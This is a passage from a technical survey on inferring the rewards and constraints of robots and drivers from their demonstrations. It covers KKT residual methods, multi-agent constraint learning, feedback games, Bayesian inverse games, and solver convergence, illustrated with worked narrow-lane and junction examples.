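| Günther and colleagues, 2026 | Infinite | Depends on state and actions in a known way | None | 20 demonstrations with exact actions | The full set of costs that fit the behaviour |
| Ren and Kamgarpour, 2026 | Finite | Independent of state and actions | Shared and known | Exact policy | Behaviour, plus a bound on the loss under new dynamics in games without constraints |

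## Inference from first-order optimality conditions

Methods for linear-quadratic games search for costs that satisfy the equilibrium equations. The same approach works for nonlinear problems if the analyst requires only that the demonstration be locally optimal. At an unconstrained local optimum, the gradient of the total reward is zero, so the analyst looks for weights that make it zero at the demonstration. If there are constraints, the analyst also looks for a multiplier for each one. This approach needs no partition function or Hessian.

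### The four conditions

Let $\xi$ be a whole trajectory, with its states and actions together. Suppose that the agent maximises $R(\xi)$ subject to inequality constraints $g_j(\xi) \le 0$, such as staying out of an obstacle, and equality constraints $h_l(\xi) = 0$, which include the dynamics. If $\xi$ is a local optimum, then, except in some degenerate cases, there are multipliers $\lambda_j$ and $\nu_l$ that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions:

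| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | $g_j(\xi) \le 0$ and $h_l(\xi) = 0$ | The trajectory obeys every constraint. |
| Sign | $\lambda_j \ge 0$ | An inequality constraint can only push the agent back into the permitted region. |
| Complementary slackness | $\lambda_j\, g_j(\xi) = 0$ | A constraint pushes only where the trajectory touches it. |
| Stationarity | $\nabla R - \sum_j \lambda_j \nabla g_j - \sum_l \nu_l \nabla h_l = 0$ | The pushes exactly balance the pull of the reward. |

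For the driver who would like to pass a cyclist at 0.2 metres but must leave a full metre, the multiplier of 1.6 balances the reward gradient, which points towards the cyclist. The multipliers on the dynamics are the vectors $z_t$ from the backward pass that computes the gradient. Without other constraints, stationarity therefore means that the gradient $g_t$ from that pass is zero at every step.

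If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the analyst knows the constraints, the stationarity condition is linear in the weights and the multipliers. The analyst can see which constraints the trajectory touches, set the other multipliers to zero, and then find suitable weights with a linear programme. Real demonstrations rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so the analyst instead minimises the residual, the size of the left-hand side of the stationarity condition. This problem is convex, and solving it does not require planning a trajectory.

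### What a zero gradient leaves open

Setting every weight and multiplier to zero always satisfies the conditions, because the gradient is then zero everywhere. The analyst has to exclude this solution with a normalisation, such as fixing one weight at 1. In the earlier example of the driver with reward $-a(u-1)^2 - bu^2$ who passes a cyclist at $u = 0.75$, the gradient is $0.5a - 1.5b$. Setting it to zero gives $a/b = 3$ but does not determine the size of the weights. In the quadratic approximation, the curvature of the reward and the scatter of the demonstrations determine that size.

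With imperfect demonstrations, the normalisation can also change the estimated ratio $a/b$. For the two demonstrations at 0.65 and 0.85, minimising the squared residuals gives $a/b \approx 2.4$ with $b = 1$, about 3.2 with $a = 1$, and exactly 3 with $a + b = 1$. The residual grows with the weights, so minimising it shrinks whichever weight is free. Fixing $a + b$ avoids this because it fixes the curvature. Levine and Koltun's likelihood does not require a choice of normalisation because it divides the squared gradient by the curvature.

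A zero gradient also doesn't distinguish a maximum from a minimum. If a driver stays exactly in the middle of the lane, at $u = 0$, the rewards $-u^2$ and $+u^2$ both satisfy the first-order condition, but a robot that planned with $+u^2$ would drive off the road. The analyst can prevent this by checking the curvature or by restricting the signs of the weights in advance.

If the analyst doesn't know the constraints either, a limit can look like a preference. The driver at 0.75 metres may be trading clearance against staying central, with $a/b = 3$, or may not care about clearance at all ($a = 0$) but have to leave at least 0.75 metres, in which case the multiplier is $1.5b$. Every ratio $a/b$ between 0 and 3 fits, with a suitable multiplier. A change in conditions would distinguish the two explanations. If oncoming traffic doubled $b$, a driver making the trade-off would move in to 0.6 metres,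 while a driver at a limit would stay at 0.75.

### Learning constraints from one agent

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, use the KKT conditions to find the constraints. Earlier work with these conditions mostly took the constraints as known and looked for the cost. Chou and colleagues look for the position and size of obstacles, first assuming that the cost is known and later relaxing that assumption.

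Suppose that a robot goes from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 0)$ in two steps, and its reward is minus the sum of the squared step lengths. The best midpoint is $(1, 0)$, but the demonstration goes through $(1, 0.5)$. The gradient of the reward there is $(0, -2)$, so moving the midpoint down would increase the reward. A constraint with a multiplier of 2 must offset this gradient, so an obstacle must have an edge at height 0.5, directly under the midpoint. We can't tell from the demonstration how far down the obstacle extends, because even a wall as thin as a line would explain it.

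Obstacles make the problem harder because the permitted region is not convex. A point is outside a box if it lies to the left, to the right, above or below, so only one of four inequalities has to hold. Chou and colleagues handle this choice with variables that can only be 0 or 1, and they treat complementary slackness in the same way. For a top edge at unknown height $\theta$ and a demonstrated point at height $y$ above or on it, the conditions are

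$$\lambda \le M z_1, \qquad y - \theta \le M z_2, \qquad z_1 + z_2 \le 1,$$

where $M$ is a large number. Since $z_1$ and $z_2$ can't both be 1, either the multiplier is zero or the point lies on the edge. The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, which standard software can solve. It is exact when the unknown parameters only shift the edges. When they also tilt or reshape them, stationarity contains products of unknown multipliers and unknown parameters. Chou and colleagues then solve a looser version that can't return the parameters but can still test whether a given point is safe.

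Usually many sets of parameters satisfy the KKT conditions. Let $\mathcal F$ contain all of them. A point is guaranteed safe if it lies outside the obstacles under every member of $\mathcal F$, guaranteed unsafe if it lies inside them under every member, and otherwise undecided. To test a point, the analyst adds the constraint that it is unsafe. If the programme then has no solution, the point is safe. These guarantees hold because the true parameters satisfy the KKT conditions and therefore belong to $\mathcal F$, so anything true under every member is true under them.

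This proof requires demonstrations that are exactly locally optimal and a correct form for the constraint. For imperfect demonstrations, Chou and colleagues instead minimise the residual of the optimality conditions, and lose the guarantee. They point out that it is generally unknown how a given loss of reward translates into a violation of these conditions.

An analyst who assumes global optimality can learn more, because any trajectory with a higher reward than the demonstration must then be forbidden. In the two-step example, every midpoint $(1, y)$ with $y$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ would have given a higher reward, so the analyst infers that the obstacle is at least one metre high. Chou and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, assuming local optimality never reveals more unsafe points than assuming global optimality. But if the obstacle is really ten centimetres high and the robot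 overlooked the straight path below it, the analyst marks safe space as blocked. An analyst who made the same assumption about the driver on the river road would wrongly conclude that the motorway was closed.

Uncertainty about the cost can make a demonstration uninformative about obstacles. Chou and colleagues tried two families of costs on the same demonstrations around a box. The first had two weights, each between $-5$ and 5. Negative weights describe a demonstrator who wants the longest possible path, which explains the detour without any obstacle, so the method learned nothing about the box. The second had 20 weights, all positive, and the method recovered the box completely. Whether any cost in the family could explain the detour without an obstacle mattered much more than the number of unknown weights.

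In the most realistic test, a seven-joint robot arm had to serve drinks at a bar. Chou and colleagues recorded five imperfect human demonstrations in virtual reality and inferred 15 parameters from them, including the edges of the bar top and cabinet, how far the glass could tilt, and how close the arm could come to the customer. Their method recovered all the safe and unsafe regions. An earlier method, which samples lower-cost trajectories and marks them as forbidden, did not identify the bar top or the cabinet as unsafe. In a second test, the method had to infer 23 parameters from six computer-generated quadrotor flights. A single box could not explain the flights, so the algorithm added a second, consistent with the two buildings in the simulation.

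### Choosing informative demonstrations

A demonstration reveals a constraint only where the two touch, so its start and goal affect what can be learned from it. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) let the learner request the start and goal of the next demonstration. They describe the obstacle by an unknown function that is positive inside, negative outside and zero on the boundary, and model this function with a Gaussian process. At each point where a demonstration touches the boundary, the function is zero and the stationarity condition gives the direction of its gradient.

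The algorithm then draws several plausible functions from the Gaussian process. On the boundary of each, it finds the point of greatest model uncertainty and picks a start and a goal so that a short path between them should press against the boundary there. The right placement depends on whether the obstacle bulges out or curves in at that point. Since this is unknown, the algorithm requests one start-goal pair for each case.

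In simulations, Qiu and colleagues compared this with random starts and goals. The table gives the percentage of test points each method misclassified as safe or unsafe.

| Task | Chosen demonstrations | Random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first obstacle | 0.04 | 2.12 |
| Wheeled robot, second obstacle | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Wheeled robot, third obstacle | 0.44 | 5.08 |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 0.81 | 5.77 |

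Most of the errors with random demonstrations were near the boundaries, where they matter most for a robot. However, the simulated demonstrator solved exactly the problem that the learner assumed, which a person might not do. A person might also be unable to carry out some requests, since the algorithm accepts starts and goals with only an estimated 55% chance of being safe, or 30% in one case. Qiu and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a real seven-jointed arm, but they give no accuracy figures for it because sampling a seven-dimensional space is difficult.

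### Constraints between agents

With several agents, the analyst writes down the same four conditions for each one and takes the gradient only with respect to that agent's own states and actions:

$$\nabla_{\xi_i} R_i - \sum_j \lambda_{i,j} \nabla_{\xi_i} g_{i,j} - \sum_l \nu_{i,l} \nabla_{\xi_i} h_{i,l} = 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i .$$

A local Nash equilibrium must satisfy every agent's first-order conditions at once. In *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*, Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025) use these conditions to learn the constraints between agents, such as a minimum distance. They mostly assume that the analyst knows every agent's reward, the dynamics and the general form of the constraint. As in the single-agent case, they prove that a trajectory is safe if it satisfies the constraint under every parameter value still consistent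 with the demonstrations.

Suppose that two cars meet on a narrow lane. Driver $i$ receives reward $-u_i^2$ for moving over by $u_i$ metres, but requires at least $d_i$ metres of extra space in total, so $u_1 + u_2 \ge d_i$. If the cars move over by 0.3 and 0.7 metres, both drivers' reward gradients are nonzero, so both constraints must bind and $d_1 = d_2 = 1$. If the first car stays put and the second moves over by two metres, the second driver's multiplier is 4, so $d_2 = 2$. The first driver's gradient is zero, so their multiplier is also zero, and $d_1$ could be anything up to two metres.

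More demonstrations would not help in the last case. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the other constraints always keep the agents strictly clear of one limit, demonstrations at a local Nash equilibrium can't determine that limit. In their example, one agent keeps at least one metre away and the other at least two, so the data would also fit a limit of 1.5 metres for the first agent. The ambiguity matters when the first agent meets someone else. To be certain of respecting this agent's limit, a robot has to keep two metres away, even though one would be enough.

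In simulations with wheeled robots and quadcopters, the method recovered limits of several shapes, including a requirement to keep another robot in view. When Zhang and colleagues wrongly specified that an elliptical limit was made of boxes, three boxes approximated the ellipse well and satisfied the conditions exactly. The method also recovered a box-shaped limit from a recording of four quadcopters, but it could not determine some of the sides because two quadcopters never touched them. The estimate of a box was less accurate for real wheeled robots, whose movements were not quite an equilibrium, but the planned trajectories were still safe.

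Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with one that infers costs, representing collision avoidance as a penalty on closeness, $-\log$ of the squared distance, with an unknown weight. Over 100 pairs of starts and goals, plans based on the inferred penalty violated the true minimum distance 36% of the time, while plans based on the learned constraint never did. A planner can satisfy a hard limit more easily when it represents the limit as a constraint, but this penalty could not have represented the true limit, because it becomes infinite only at zero distance and has no parameter for the radius. A penalty with an adjustable radius would have been a stronger baseline.

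Another comparison treated the agents as a team with a single controller. It failed on two agents with limits of 1 and $\sqrt 2$, leaving a residual of 2.5. The narrow lane example illustrates the failure, because a team that needed two metres of space would have moved each car by one metre, but one car did all the moving.

The third comparison is harder to interpret. Three quadcopters had limits of 6, 8 and 9, and Zhang and colleagues fitted the second one with Chou and colleagues' single-agent method, which treats the others as moving obstacles. The fit left a residual of 1.8. They attribute this to the second quadcopter staying 8 units from the first and 9 from the third, which no single radius accounts for. But in the conditions above, each agent's equations contain only its own limit and multipliers, with the other agents' paths held fixed. The single-agent method solves the same equations,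 so a radius of 8 should have satisfied them. Perhaps the simulated quadcopters also took each other's limits into account, or the baseline differed in some other way.

### Open-loop and feedback strategies

Treating the other agents as moving obstacles is correct when they have committed to their plans, as in an open-loop equilibrium, but not when they respond to what they see. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (Li, Chiu et al., 2023) illustrates the difference with a leader that wants to bring a follower to the origin but doesn't care about its own position, and a follower that wants to catch the leader.

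A two-step version on a line can be solved by hand. Both agents start at the same point, one metre from the origin. At each step, the leader's reward is minus the follower's squared distance from the origin, and the follower's is minus the squared gap between them. Each agent's reward also falls by the square of its own move. In the open-loop equilibrium, neither agent moves. The leader gains nothing by moving because the follower's plan is fixed, and the follower gains nothing because it is already at the leader's position.

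In the feedback equilibrium, the follower closes half of any gap at the last step. The leader's condition for its first move $u$ is then

$$-2u - 2 \cdot \tfrac12\, p = 0,$$

where $p$ is the follower's final position and $\tfrac12$ is the follower's feedback gain. The leader moves 0.36 metres towards the origin, and the follower ends at 0.71. The open-loop condition replaces the gain with zero, which leaves $u = 0$.

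An analyst who sees this movement and assumes open-loop strategies can't learn that the leader wants to guide the follower, because the weight on the follower's position drops out of the leader's first-order conditions. If the analyst also allows a weight on the leader's own distance from the origin, minimising the squared residual gives 0.22 for that weight, although its true value is zero, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the leader itself wanted to go to the origin.

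The feedback conditions are much harder to use because each agent's condition at one step contains the other agents' gains at later steps, which depend on everyone's rewards and on even later gains. Li and colleagues therefore expect residual methods to have numerical problems in nonlinear feedback games. They instead solve the game for each trial set of weights, using the iterative linear-quadratic method of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, and compare the resulting trajectory with the data. To improve the weights, they compute an approximate gradient, treating the last linear-quadratic approximation as independent of the weights. Following this gradient steadily reduced the average error in their tests.

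### Noisy and incomplete recordings

Another advantage of solving the game is that it avoids the need residual methods have for a complete and accurate record of the states and actions. Suppose a camera measures a car's position ten times a second with a standard error of five centimetres. An acceleration estimated from three successive positions would have a standard error of about 12 metres per second squared, which is more than the deceleration of a car braking hard. A residual computed from such estimates would mostly reflect the camera's errors.

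The usual remedy is to estimate the true trajectory together with the weights. If $y_t$ is the measurement at time $t$ and $o(x_t)$ is what a perfect sensor would record, the analyst solves

$$\min_{\theta,\, \xi} \sum_t \lVert y_t - o(x_t) \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that } \xi \text{ is an equilibrium for the weights } \theta .$$

If the errors are normally distributed with equal variance, this method is maximum likelihood estimation. The analyst can leave out moments when a car was hidden, because the equilibrium conditions still constrain the trajectory there. However, the problem is no longer convex, since both the weights and the trajectory are unknown.

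Li and colleagues tested their feedback version on two simulated cars, one of which tries to guide the other into a lane. The recording covered 40 time steps, with the cars hidden for nine of them, and included positions and headings but not speeds. They generated ten datasets at each of ten noise levels. Their method predicted the true trajectories better than an open-loop method, including from new starting points. This shows that the choice of equilibrium matters, but not which one suits real drivers, because the simulated cars played the feedback equilibrium.

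### Bayesian inverse games

Several reward functions can fit the same demonstrations perfectly. Li and colleagues construct a game in which two unrelated pairs of weights produce the same trajectories from every starting point, so maximum likelihood cannot distinguish them. Early in an interaction, there may also be too little data to estimate the weights well. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* that a single best estimate is then dangerous, because a planner treats it as certain.

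Suppose that a robot car wants to cross a junction as another car approaches. From experience, 30% of such cars turn left across the robot's path and 70% go straight. The other car slows slightly, which is a little more likely if it is going straight (probability 0.5) than if it is turning (0.4). If the robot uses maximum likelihood, it concludes that the car is going straight and crosses. Bayes' rule gives a 26% chance of a left turn, which is more than enough reason to wait. Suppose the robot also sees that the car's indicator is on. 90% of turning drivers use the indicator, and 2% of the others leave it on by mistake, so the probability of a left turn rises to 94%.

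Exact calculation is intractable when the weights can take any value. Jain and colleagues describe two earlier approximations. A particle filter keeps many candidate sets of weights and must solve a game for each set while the robot is driving. An unscented Kalman filter requires solving fewer games, but its belief has a single peak, so it can't represent "either straight or left".

Their own method does the heavy computation in advance by training a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The first turns observations into a probability distribution over hidden variables, and the second normally turns those variables back into data. Here the second network instead produces the weights of a game, and a differentiable solver computes the Nash equilibrium for those weights. Training adjusts both networks until the computed trajectories resemble the recorded ones, so nobody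 has to label the drivers' true aims. On the road, the networks produce samples of plausible weights without solving any games. The first network can also take camera images, which help most when a car has just appeared and has no recorded trajectory.

Jain and colleagues report that their method gives better inference than maximum likelihood and safer decisions without a loss of efficiency, including in CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic images. But the solver computes open-loop equilibria, so the method can't represent a driver who moves to influence another. Training also compares only observable behaviour, so the data can't correct the relative probabilities the prior assigns to weights that always produce the same behaviour.

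### When both agents are learning

All these methods assume that the observed agents already know each other's rewards. A robot that interacts with a person often has to learn the person's reward while the person is still learning the robot's. Peer-aware cost estimation models the other agent's learning.

In the narrow-lane example, each driver receives $-(1 - u_1 - u_2)^2 - c_i u_i^2$. Suppose a human and a robot both have $c = 1$, but the human wrongly believes that the robot has $c = 3$ and will hardly move over. The human therefore moves over by 0.43 metres instead of the equilibrium 0.33. A robot that assumes the human knows its reward infers $c = 0.67$ for the human, which overstates the human's willingness to make room.

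At the next meeting, the human has seen the robot move over and corrected the mistake, so they move over by only 0.33 metres. The same robot now infers $c = 1$ and concludes that the human has become less considerate. A peer-aware robot that models the human's belief correctly infers $c = 1$ both times. But a robot can't distinguish the belief from the preference using a single meeting, since a human with $c = 0.67$ and a correct belief would also have moved over by 0.43 metres. It needs several meetings and a reasonable model of how people learn, and an error in that model will bias its estimate of the human's reward.

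## Computational cost and convergence

Most methods for inferring rewards search over reward weights and, for each set of weights they try, solve an inner problem to predict what agents with those weights would do. Solving the inner problem takes most of the computing time. With several agents, the inner problem may have several solutions, or a solver may fail to find any.

### The outer search and the inner problem

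Levine and Koltun's method and its two-agent extension in *Diversity in Action* expand around the recorded paths instead of predicting behaviour, so each trial set of weights takes one backward recursion. Methods based on first-order residuals don't predict behaviour either. Mehr and colleagues and Li and colleagues, however, solve a game for every trial set of weights.

Solving a game fully can take much longer than running one iteration of the solver. In the intersection game of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, an iteration took under 8 milliseconds and a full solution under 250. At those speeds, an outer search with 500 steps and 100 recordings of such an intersection would take about three and a half hours if it solved all 50,000 games fully, and less than seven minutes if it ran one iteration for each.

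### Differentiating through an equilibrium

Gradient ascent on the weights requires knowing how the predicted behaviour changes with them. Muench and colleagues compute this by differentiating through their single backward recursion. An iterative game solver may run dozens of recursions, and there are two common ways to differentiate its result.

Unrolling applies the chain rule backwards through every iteration, so the computer has to store them all. *Neural Parameter Calibration for Finite-State Mean Field Games* (2026), which fits models of very large populations, avoids unrolling because of its memory use and unstable gradients. It uses implicit differentiation, which needs only the final equilibrium. Let $G(u, \theta)$ stack the gradients of every agent's reward with respect to that agent's own actions. At an unconstrained open-loop equilibrium $u^*$, this vector is zero. It must stay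 zero when the weights change slightly, which gives

$$\frac{\partial u^*}{\partial \theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial u}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial G}{\partial \theta}.$$

To find the gradient of a single measure of fit, the analyst solves one linear system, however many weights there are.

On the narrow lane, where driver $i$ dislikes moving over with weight $c_i$, the equilibrium satisfies

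$$(1+c_1)u_1 + u_2 = 1, \qquad u_1 + (1+c_2)u_2 = 1 .$$

When both weights are 1, the derivative with respect to $c_1$ is $-2/9$ for the first driver and $+1/9$ for the second. So if the first driver becomes slightly more reluctant, the second makes up half of the lost space.

This method is fast enough to run while a robot is moving. *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora, 2022) uses a differentiable game solver to update a robot's estimate of the other agents' objectives while the robot plans. *Aerial GRIPPER* (2026) uses implicit gradients in a real-time planner.

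A compromise is to find the equilibrium first and then unroll only a few more iterations. If both drivers on the narrow lane repeatedly choose their best reply to the other's last move, one unrolled round gives $-0.167$ for the first driver's derivative and three rounds give $-0.208$, compared with the exact $-0.222$. *Truncated Differentiation Through Primal-Dual Solvers for Inverse Potential Mean-Field Games* (2026) proves that the truncated gradient approaches the implicit one as the number of unrolled steps grows, if the unrolling starts at the exact equilibrium. With few steps, a change that improves the truncated objective may not improve the true one.

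Implicit differentiation fails when the matrix $\partial G/\partial u$ has no inverse. If neither driver minds moving over ($c_1 = c_2 = 0$), every way of dividing the metre between them is an equilibrium, so the derivative doesn't exist. *Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games* (2023), which solves a game and then takes an implicit gradient step in each round, assumes that the corresponding matrix is invertible. *Cost Design in Atomic Routing Games* (2022) notes that without this condition its formulas give only a proxy for the gradient.

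Even with an exact gradient, the outer search may reach different weights depending on where it starts, because the best-fitting weights can form separate regions, as Li and colleagues show.

### Blocks in the backward recursion

As with one agent, the amount of computation in the recursion grows linearly with the length of the recording and roughly with the cube of the number of state dimensions. Adding agents also increases the number of blocks in the coupled equations. With two agents, the linear system for the mean actions has four blocks: $M_{11}$, $M_{12}$, $M_{21}$ and $M_{22}$. Each agent's value function depends on both agents' states, so it has three distinct curvature blocks, one for each agent's state and one for the cross term. With five agents, each of the five value functions has 15 such blocks.

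| | Two agents | Five agents | $N$ agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks in the system for the mean actions | 4 | 25 | $N^2$ |
| Feedback gains, one for each agent's response to each agent's state | 4 | 25 | $N^2$ |
| Distinct curvature blocks in all the value functions | 6 | 75 | $N^2(N+1)/2$ |
| Slope vectors in all the value functions | 4 | 25 | $N^2$ |

Suppose each agent is a car with four state dimensions and two controls. The joint state has 8 dimensions for two cars and 20 for five. One matrix product for each car's value function then takes $2 \times 8^3 = 1{,}024$ multiplications in total for two cars and $5 \times 20^3 = 40{,}000$ for five, or 39 times as many. These products account for most of the computation, which therefore grows roughly as $N^4$ for $N$ cars.

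*An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (2019) describes computation as scaling cubically with both the state dimension and the number of players. Each added car also adds state dimensions, so this bound would allow computation to grow 244-fold from two cars to five. The bound is too pessimistic here because each car has only two controls. A grid with 50 values per dimension would scale far worse, from about $4 \times 10^{13}$ cells for two cars to $10^{34}$ for five. The mixed-integer programmes for learning constraints can also take exponential time in the worst case.

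Muench and colleagues derived and tested the recursion only for two agents. They note that with more agents, each agent must also consider how the others react to each other.

### Why game solvers diverge or disagree

The total computation needed to solve a game also depends on the number of iterations, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues have no theoretical bound on that number. Their solver often diverged when it adopted each new solution in full, because the new trajectory was too far from the one used for the approximation.

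Full steps can diverge even with one agent and one action. Suppose a driver chooses an offset $u$ from the lane centre, with reward $-\sqrt{1+u^2}$. The quadratic approximation at $u$ peaks at $-u^3$, so a full step moves the driver there. Starting from 0.9 metres, full steps lead to $-0.73$, $0.39$ and $-0.06$, and soon reach the centre, but starting from 1.5 metres, they lead to $-3.4$, $38$ and about $-57{,}000$.

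A solver for one agent can prevent this by checking the reward after each step and trying a shorter step if the reward falls, as it does from $-1.8$ to $-3.5$ on the first bad step. In a game, this check doesn't work because a step towards equilibrium may lower one agent's reward while raising another's.

The order of updates also affects convergence. The two drivers on the narrow lane halve their distance from equilibrium in each round if they respond to each other simultaneously, and cut it to a quarter if they take turns. Handwerker and colleagues analyse the same difference in linear-quadratic games with noise that depends on the state and actions, and give a condition under which taking turns is faster. They note that even linear-quadratic games can have several equilibria, so they can only establish convergence near a particular one.

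In nonlinear games, different starting points often lead to different equilibria. When two cars merge, either can go first, and a solver that starts with one car ahead tends to keep it ahead. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found the same sensitivity to the starting point in a simulation of three people trading places in a narrow hallway. This also affects the outer search, because if the solver predicts the wrong order of passing, the learner may change the drivers' weights to correct an error that came from the starting point.

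A local equilibrium may also be far from any Nash equilibrium. Suppose two drivers both take the river road, which takes 25 minutes, when the motorway takes 20, and sharing either road adds two minutes to each trip. Each driver takes 27 minutes, and no small change of route shortens the trip. If one switched to the motorway, that driver would take 20 minutes. The other would then do better to follow, taking 22 minutes instead of 25 alone on the river road. The only Nash equilibrium therefore has both on the motorway. Derivatives computed along the river road don't reveal this, and they place no upper limit on the gain from a large deviation.

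### A comparison with value iteration

Muench and colleagues compared their iterative solver with value iteration on a simulated zebra crossing. Value iteration applies the soft Bellman equation to a grid of states and actions. They ran it for one agent at a time, holding the other's policy fixed, until both policies converged. The pedestrian's reward was quadratic, while the car's included a nonquadratic term for the interaction.

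The iterative solver's average paths were close to those from value iteration, but it settled in local optima and slightly overshot or undershot them, depending on its starting trajectories. Its scatter matched value iteration for the pedestrian but was too small for the car. Fitting real behaviour with a model that predicts too little scatter would tend to produce weights that are too small. Muench and colleagues show curves for this one scenario but give no error figures. Value iteration with alternating updates could itself settle on one of several equilibria.

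With known rewards, the solver took 0.5 seconds on a graphics card to predict behaviour for a single 12-step trajectory and 0.6 seconds for a batch of 100. These times don't include learning the reward weights.

### Shorter steps and several starts

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues reduce divergence by adopting only a small fraction of the planned change in actions, while keeping the new feedback gains. Their algorithm typically converged with a fraction of 0.01, although they can't guarantee convergence from every starting point. If each iteration removes 1% of the remaining distance to the solution, removing 99% of the initial distance takes about 460 iterations, or almost four seconds at 8 milliseconds each. They solved the intersection game in a quarter of a second, presumably with larger steps or a looser stopping rule.

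*Multimodal Maximum Entropy Dynamic Games* (So, Stachowicz and Theodorou, 2022) chooses the step size by checking the largest of the agents' gradients instead of their rewards. In the lane example, the first bad step would increase the gradient from 0.83 to 0.96, so this check would reject it. However, a small gradient can also occur at a minimum, and neither kind of step control helps the solver leave a poor local equilibrium.

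Starting the solver from several trajectories can reveal other equilibria. Muench and colleagues' timings suggest that 100 starts can take only 20% longer than one on suitable hardware. So and colleagues run one start on each processor core and use clustering to remove duplicate results. More starts don't guarantee finding the right equilibrium, and a planner still has to decide which one the other agents are following.

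### Mixtures over local equilibria

A planner can also keep several equilibria and assign each a probability. *MPOGames* (Drews et al., 2022) illustrates why this matters with a one-step game. The second player wants to go to $+1$ or $-1$, with a slight preference for $+1$, and the first wants to be close to the second. Under the exact maximum entropy model, the second player's actions form two overlapping Gaussians centred at $\pm 0.75$. The first player therefore stays near the middle, with a mean action of about 0.03. (The formula printed in the paper gives about 0.01.) A single quadratic approximation sends the first player to $0.55$ or $-0.55$, depending on the starting point. Mixing the two solutions with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 brings the first player's mean back to about zero.

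If each of $N$ agents has $A$ possible modes of behaviour over $T$ steps, finding the equilibrium takes on the order of $T A^N$ evaluations, which quickly becomes unmanageable as $N$ grows. For three modes and 50 steps, that is about 12,000 evaluations with five agents and three million with ten.

Both papers avoid this growth by assuming that the other agents all know which equilibrium they are following and wrongly believe that the planner knows it too. These agents therefore behave exactly as in that equilibrium, so the planner can infer it from their actions using Bayes' rule. To keep the calculation fast, the planner also assumes that it will learn the equilibrium after one step, so it never acts just to find out what the others intend.

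In simulated merges where the planner considered only one equilibrium, the cars sometimes crashed because each car's plan assumed the other would yield, and sometimes stopped because both yielded. With noiseless observations, planners that inferred the equilibrium merged safely. In a simulated race, the mixture was the only method tested that let a slower car effectively block a faster one that could overtake on either side.

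These methods plan with known rewards. A mixture might also improve reward inference, because it could use how often drivers choose each order of passing, but neither paper tests this.

### Games that reduce to one optimisation

In a potential game, a single function $P$ captures every agent's incentive to deviate:

$$R_i(u_i, u_{-i}) - R_i(u_i', u_{-i}) = P(u_i, u_{-i}) - P(u_i', u_{-i}) .$$

Any actions that maximise $P$ are a Nash equilibrium, since an agent who could gain by deviating would also increase $P$. The narrow lane is a potential game with

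$$P = -(1-u_1-u_2)^2 - c_1u_1^2 - c_2u_2^2 .$$

With both weights at 1, each driver moves over by a third of a metre at the maximum. Maximising the sum of the drivers' rewards, as a single controller would, counts the shared first term twice. A solver can also use $P$ to check whether each step is an improvement, a safeguard that games normally lack.

In *Efficient Constrained Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization using Dynamic Potential Games*, Bhatt, Jia and Mehr (2022) show that a game has a potential if each agent's reward depends only on its own states and actions and the agents interact only through shared constraints. They simulated four agents trading places across a three-metre square from 200 random sets of starting conditions. Their method took 26 milliseconds on average, compared with 577 milliseconds for Algames, a solver for general constrained games.

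The method is fast, but it requires that no agent's reward depend directly on another agent's position. It also finds only open-loop equilibria, which a robot must recompute as it moves. When several equilibria satisfy the constraints, the method favours the one that maximises the potential. Suppose two drivers are equally averse to moving over and must together create one metre of space. Moves of 0.3 and 0.7 metres are an equilibrium, but maximising the potential gives 0.5 each. An analyst who saw the uneven split and assumed it maximised the potential would infer that the first driver disliked moving over 2.3 times as much as the second.

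A potential can have several local maxima, so the starting point may still matter. *Learning Game-Theoretic Models of Multiagent Trajectories Using Implicit Layers* (2020) treats each region with a single maximum separately. Each maximum is a local Nash equilibrium, and implicit differentiation gives its gradient.

### Learning the weights in advance

In the forward-inverse framework that Liu and colleagues published in August 2026, a neural network predicts the weights of each agent's cost function from the agents' recent movements and, if available, a map. The forward solver then uses these weights. To train the network, Liu and colleagues compare each of 500 demonstrations with 30 trajectories sampled beforehand, so they don't have to solve a new game whenever the network changes.

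In tests with 20 simulated agents, estimating the weights with gradients instead of the network raised the average trajectory error from 18.6 to 24.7 and the number of collisions from 4 to 8. With two agents, the errors were almost the same, but there were two collisions without the network and none with it. In a separate test, removing the solver's penalty for departing from a reference policy slowed convergence. However, the penalty also changes the game, so the solution is no longer an equilibrium of the agents' original costs.

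In tests with two real robots and a person, planning took 35 milliseconds per step, well within the 100 available. Each calculation started from the previous solution and stopped after at most 15 iterations, whether or not it had converged. Liu and colleagues prove that each iteration's simplified game has a unique solution of the required form if its linear equations do, but they don't prove that the iterations converge. Their numerical comparisons used simulated demonstrations, so they don't show how well the network would predict the weights of real drivers.

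## Which rewards one agent's behaviour can identify

Even with unlimited, error-free recordings of one driver, an analyst would find many rewards that explain the driving equally well. Some differences between these rewards are harmless, but others would change how a robot using the inferred reward behaves in a new city.

### Constants, scale and potential shaping

If all trajectories have the same number of steps, adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes no choice, because it raises every trajectory's total equally. But if the driver can end the trip early, an extra unit of reward per minute makes long trips more attractive.

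The scale of the reward is harder to separate from the randomness of the choices. In the maximum entropy model, doubling both the reward and the temperature leaves every probability the same, so a steady driver with weak preferences behaves exactly like an erratic one with strong preferences. Levine and Koltun's method can estimate the size of the weights from the scatter in the demonstrations only because it sets the temperature to one by convention. The scale usually doesn't matter, since it never changes which of two policies is better.

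Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999, is a much larger ambiguity. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, and add

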